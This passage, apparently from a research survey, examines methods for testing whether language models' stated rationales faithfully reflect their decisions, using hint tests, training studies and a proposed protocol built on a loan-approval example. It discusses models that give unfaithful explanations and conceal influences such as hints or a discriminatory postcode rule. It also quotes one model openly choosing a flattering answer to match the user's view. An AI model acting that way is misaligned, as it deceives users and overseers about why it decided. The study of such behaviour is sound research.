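Scores were generally lower when the smaller Qwen model wrote its own explanations. Its explanations of analogies and counts often left out the edited fact, so the supposedly faithful ones may not have been faithful. This part of the study used a prefill: after the model's answer and a user's request for a reason, the model's next turn began with "Because". On these explanations, CC-SHAP scored 0.55 for fact-checking, 0.23 for analogies, 0.41 for counting and 0.58 for multi-step questions.

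A fact stated in the prompt also differs from a rule learned in training. Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tasks with MEMIT, which edits the model's parameters, and concluded that the choice of method made little difference. On fact-checking, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.91. But that figure depends on the two tests that score near zero with both methods, and without them the correlation between the published scores is −0.37.

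Studies that established the known answers in other ways also found that the tests were weak. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, designed tasks whose outputs reveal which intermediate steps a model must have computed. They labelled 3,066 chains of reasoning from ten models and found that most tests performed near chance. The best AUC was 0.70 for whole chains and 0.59 for single steps, where 0.5 is chance.

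*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026) used human annotations to compare eleven ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning, and found detection harder with more advanced models. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, 2026) used the same annotations but assessed correct and wrong answers separately. On correct answers, the tests scored 0.63 to 0.67 and a language model acting as a judge scored 0.83. On wrong answers, which had most of the unfaithful reasoning, no test detectably beat chance and the judge scored 0.68. If people can't recognise faithfulness by reading, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, the judge may have scored higher simply because it agreed with the annotators about what sounds plausible.

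### Why hint tests stopped working on some models

A hint test doesn't require an edited model, because the researcher knows which hint they added to the prompt. But it can only use cases where the hint changes the answer. Suppose hints change 350 of 1,000 answers, and the model's rationale cites the hint as a reason in 40% of those 350 cases. The standard error of that rate is about 2.6 percentage points. If hints change only 10 of a newer model's answers, the standard error at the same rate is about 15 points, and those 10 questions may be unusual.

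Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. They report that Claude Opus 4 had begun to reliably ignore such hints. Anthropic then wrote in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

Hints still influence the answers of many open-weight models, which are also the easiest to prefill. The hints that Hase and Potts used in training changed 35% of the answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a broad knowledge test. Richard Young (2026) collected 10,276 examples of reasoning influenced by hints from 12 open-weight models with 7 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

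Young used three methods to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint, and argues that a single acknowledgement rate is not an objective property of a model. Prefilled rationales have the same problem, because the share counted as mentioning the postcode depends on whether the coder includes phrases like "the applicant's area".

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) add that reasoning may be faithful even if it never mentions the hint, and they caution against relying on hint tests alone. Passing a hint test is also limited evidence that a model's rationales for ordinary decisions are faithful. For example, a loan model's rationale might acknowledge the influence of a professor's opinion supplied as a hint. The same model might still cite income in a case that was decided by postcode.

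### Whether the tests suit self-explanations at all

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue more generally that language models violate three assumptions behind most faithfulness tests. These tests change the input and see whether the answer changes, so they assume that a model answers the same input consistently, that it treats similar inputs similarly, and that removing a word removes its influence. But a model may answer the same question differently in two runs, change its answer because of a missing comma, or keep predicting a sentiment when the input no longer contains any words that express it. They conclude that existing tests don't suit self-explanations, and that researchers should also judge explanations by whether they help people to act. But they accept that no one can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

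Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability out of their discussion, and Mayne and colleagues' results answer part of the objection. NSG compares real records instead of deleting words, so it avoids many of the unnatural inputs that worry Herrewijnen and colleagues. The results also held when Mayne and colleagues varied the prompts.

Mayne and colleagues also measured the effect of random variation by considering a hypothetical observer who always predicts a model's most common answer to each question. For Qwen3-32B, this observer would score an NSG of 77.8%, while the model's real explanations scored 35.6%, so random variation accounts for about a third of the gap between the real score and 100%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures are 91.0% and 34.9%, and random variation accounts for about a seventh of the gap.

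The objection still matters when a researcher wants to check one rationale. NSG is an average over many explanations, and Mayne and colleagues warn that it may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. A researcher who runs a model once before an edit and once after can't tell the effect of the edit from chance.

### Training models to pass the tests

If all faithfulness tests measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three models that reasoned before answering. They trained each model to prefer reasoning that scored well on one test, then ran the other tests. Among four tests that alter the reasoning, training on one improved results on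 another in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other, compared with about 36 expected if the tests were unrelated.

Some tests conflicted. Training on the mistake test worsened scores on the rewording test in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the rewording test favours answers that stay the same when the reasoning changes superficially, while the mistake test favours answers that respond to changes.

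*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* used a method closer to an answer prefill. The researchers inserted either a word or a user's opinion into a question and recorded whether the insertion changed the model's answer. They then gave the model the question and its new answer, and had it write an explanation. The reward was

r = 1 if the explanation mentioned the insertion exactly when the insertion had changed the answer, and 0 otherwise.

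With inserted words, the correlation between mention and influence reached 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The gains carried over to new datasets but barely to the other kind of insertion. After training on inserted words, Llama scored 0.18 on users' opinions, and the researchers found no similar transfer for Qwen or from opinions to words. They recorded each insertion's influence only once, before training, so part of the gain may come from the models' answers shifting towards those records rather than from better explanations.

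When asked to explain an answer, copies of the model trained only to predict an insertion's influence often wrote that the inserted word had made no difference. A model that can predict an influence therefore won't necessarily mention it after "because".

Gains transferred more widely with very simple explanations. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models to name the one word that mattered most to their answer. The training examples used the word w with the largest value of

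P(y | x) − P(y | x without w),

where y is the model's answer to the text x. For the larger of two models, blacking out the word it named in a social media post changed its judgement of the post's sentiment 14.0% of the time before training and 25.5% afterwards. On the same task, it also became better at blacking out a word itself and at replacing a word to change its answer, although it had practised neither. Transfer to other tasks was reliable only for naming words. Training and test both rely on removing a word, and a single word can't state a rule such as "either the postcode or the income is enough".

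Hase and Potts's training made models much more open about hints. In one example, a user who had eaten her husband's donut asked gpt-oss-120b whether this was wrong, and added that she thought it wasn't. The trained model reasoned that eating it was unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered that it wasn't wrong. On sentence inference, the share of hint-influenced answers that an observer could identify from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%. But they found no transfer in either direction between training on hints and training on ordinary changes to a question, so tests of such a model should include kinds of edit that were not in its training.

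### A protocol for a prefilled rationale

No single test can rule out every reason a rationale might be convincing but wrong, so each step below deals with a different one. In the running example, the loan model has approved an applicant with a favoured postcode, a good income and high debt, and the rationale being tested is "the income is good".

1. Let the model answer many times without a prefill, then prefill its most common answer. This excludes the possibility that the rationale defends an answer the model wouldn't normally give. If approvals and rejections are almost equal, leave that applicant out.

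2. Prefill the opposite answer and collect the same number of continuations. This shows whether the model cites income for any lending decision. If it does, frequent mentions of income after "Approve, because" tell the researcher little either way.

3. Repeat the comparison with several wordings. This excludes the possibility that one particular phrase produced the reason. The researcher should choose all the wordings before seeing any results. Otherwise, they could keep only the one that gives the expected answer.

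4. Edit the application and let the model decide again without a prefill. Change the factor that the rationale names, then the factors it leaves out, then two at a time. This excludes reasons that sound good but made no difference, and it can reveal an omitted factor that did. Add a change that shouldn't matter, such as a new telephone number, to measure how often the answer changes by chance. Suppose the model approves the original application in 97 of 100 runs, 96 with a poor income, 96 with a new telephone number and 3 with an unfavoured postcode. The income rationale is then unfaithful, however often the model gives it.

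5. Ask another model to continue from the same application, answer and "because", and compare how well the two rationales help an observer predict the loan model's other decisions. This shows whether the loan model's rationale contains anything that another reader of the application couldn't have supplied.

6. Repeat all of these steps on models trained to follow known rules. This checks whether the procedure itself can distinguish faithful rationales from plausible ones. One model could approve applicants because of their postcode and another because of their income. For applicants with both advantages, the models would give the same answer for different reasons, as in Zaman and Srivastava's pairs.

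Editing the application provides the most direct evidence, because it shows what the decision depended on. The edits need to be realistic and comparable in size. If a researcher changes one named factor but four unnamed ones, the unnamed factors will look more important simply because more of them changed. When comparing different kinds of explanation, Sun similarly removes the same number of words for each.

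The comparison with another model needs a lot of data. The largest advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations was 4.3 points of NSG. If observers are right 72.5% of the time without an explanation, that advantage adds only about 1.2 points to their accuracy. With 300 predictions, the standard error of that accuracy would be more than 2 points. The advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, so it may not depend on reasoning that an answer prefill would skip. A faithful rationale can still fail this comparison, because another model may correctly guess the reason from the application.

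A researcher would measure the whole procedure's diagnosticity by running it on both rationales for each applicant, "the postcode is favoured" and "the income is good". Each rationale is faithful to one of the trained models and unfaithful to the other, so a procedure that always ranked the more respectable reason higher would score 0.5 across the two models. With 100 pairs and no ties, a procedure would have to rank the faithful rationale higher in at least 60 for the 95% interval to exclude chance.

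The trained models should resemble the model under investigation as closely as possible. If the suspected rule is embarrassing, the installed rule should be too, because a model that readily reports a harmless preference might still hide a discriminatory one. Researchers also shouldn't rely on unfaithful examples made by telling a model to answer first and justify itself afterwards. In Angdembay's study, such examples did not carry over to human-annotated cases.

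A rationale that passes every step could still come from a different internal process than the decision it describes. Researchers with an open model can check for this by measuring attribution similarity.
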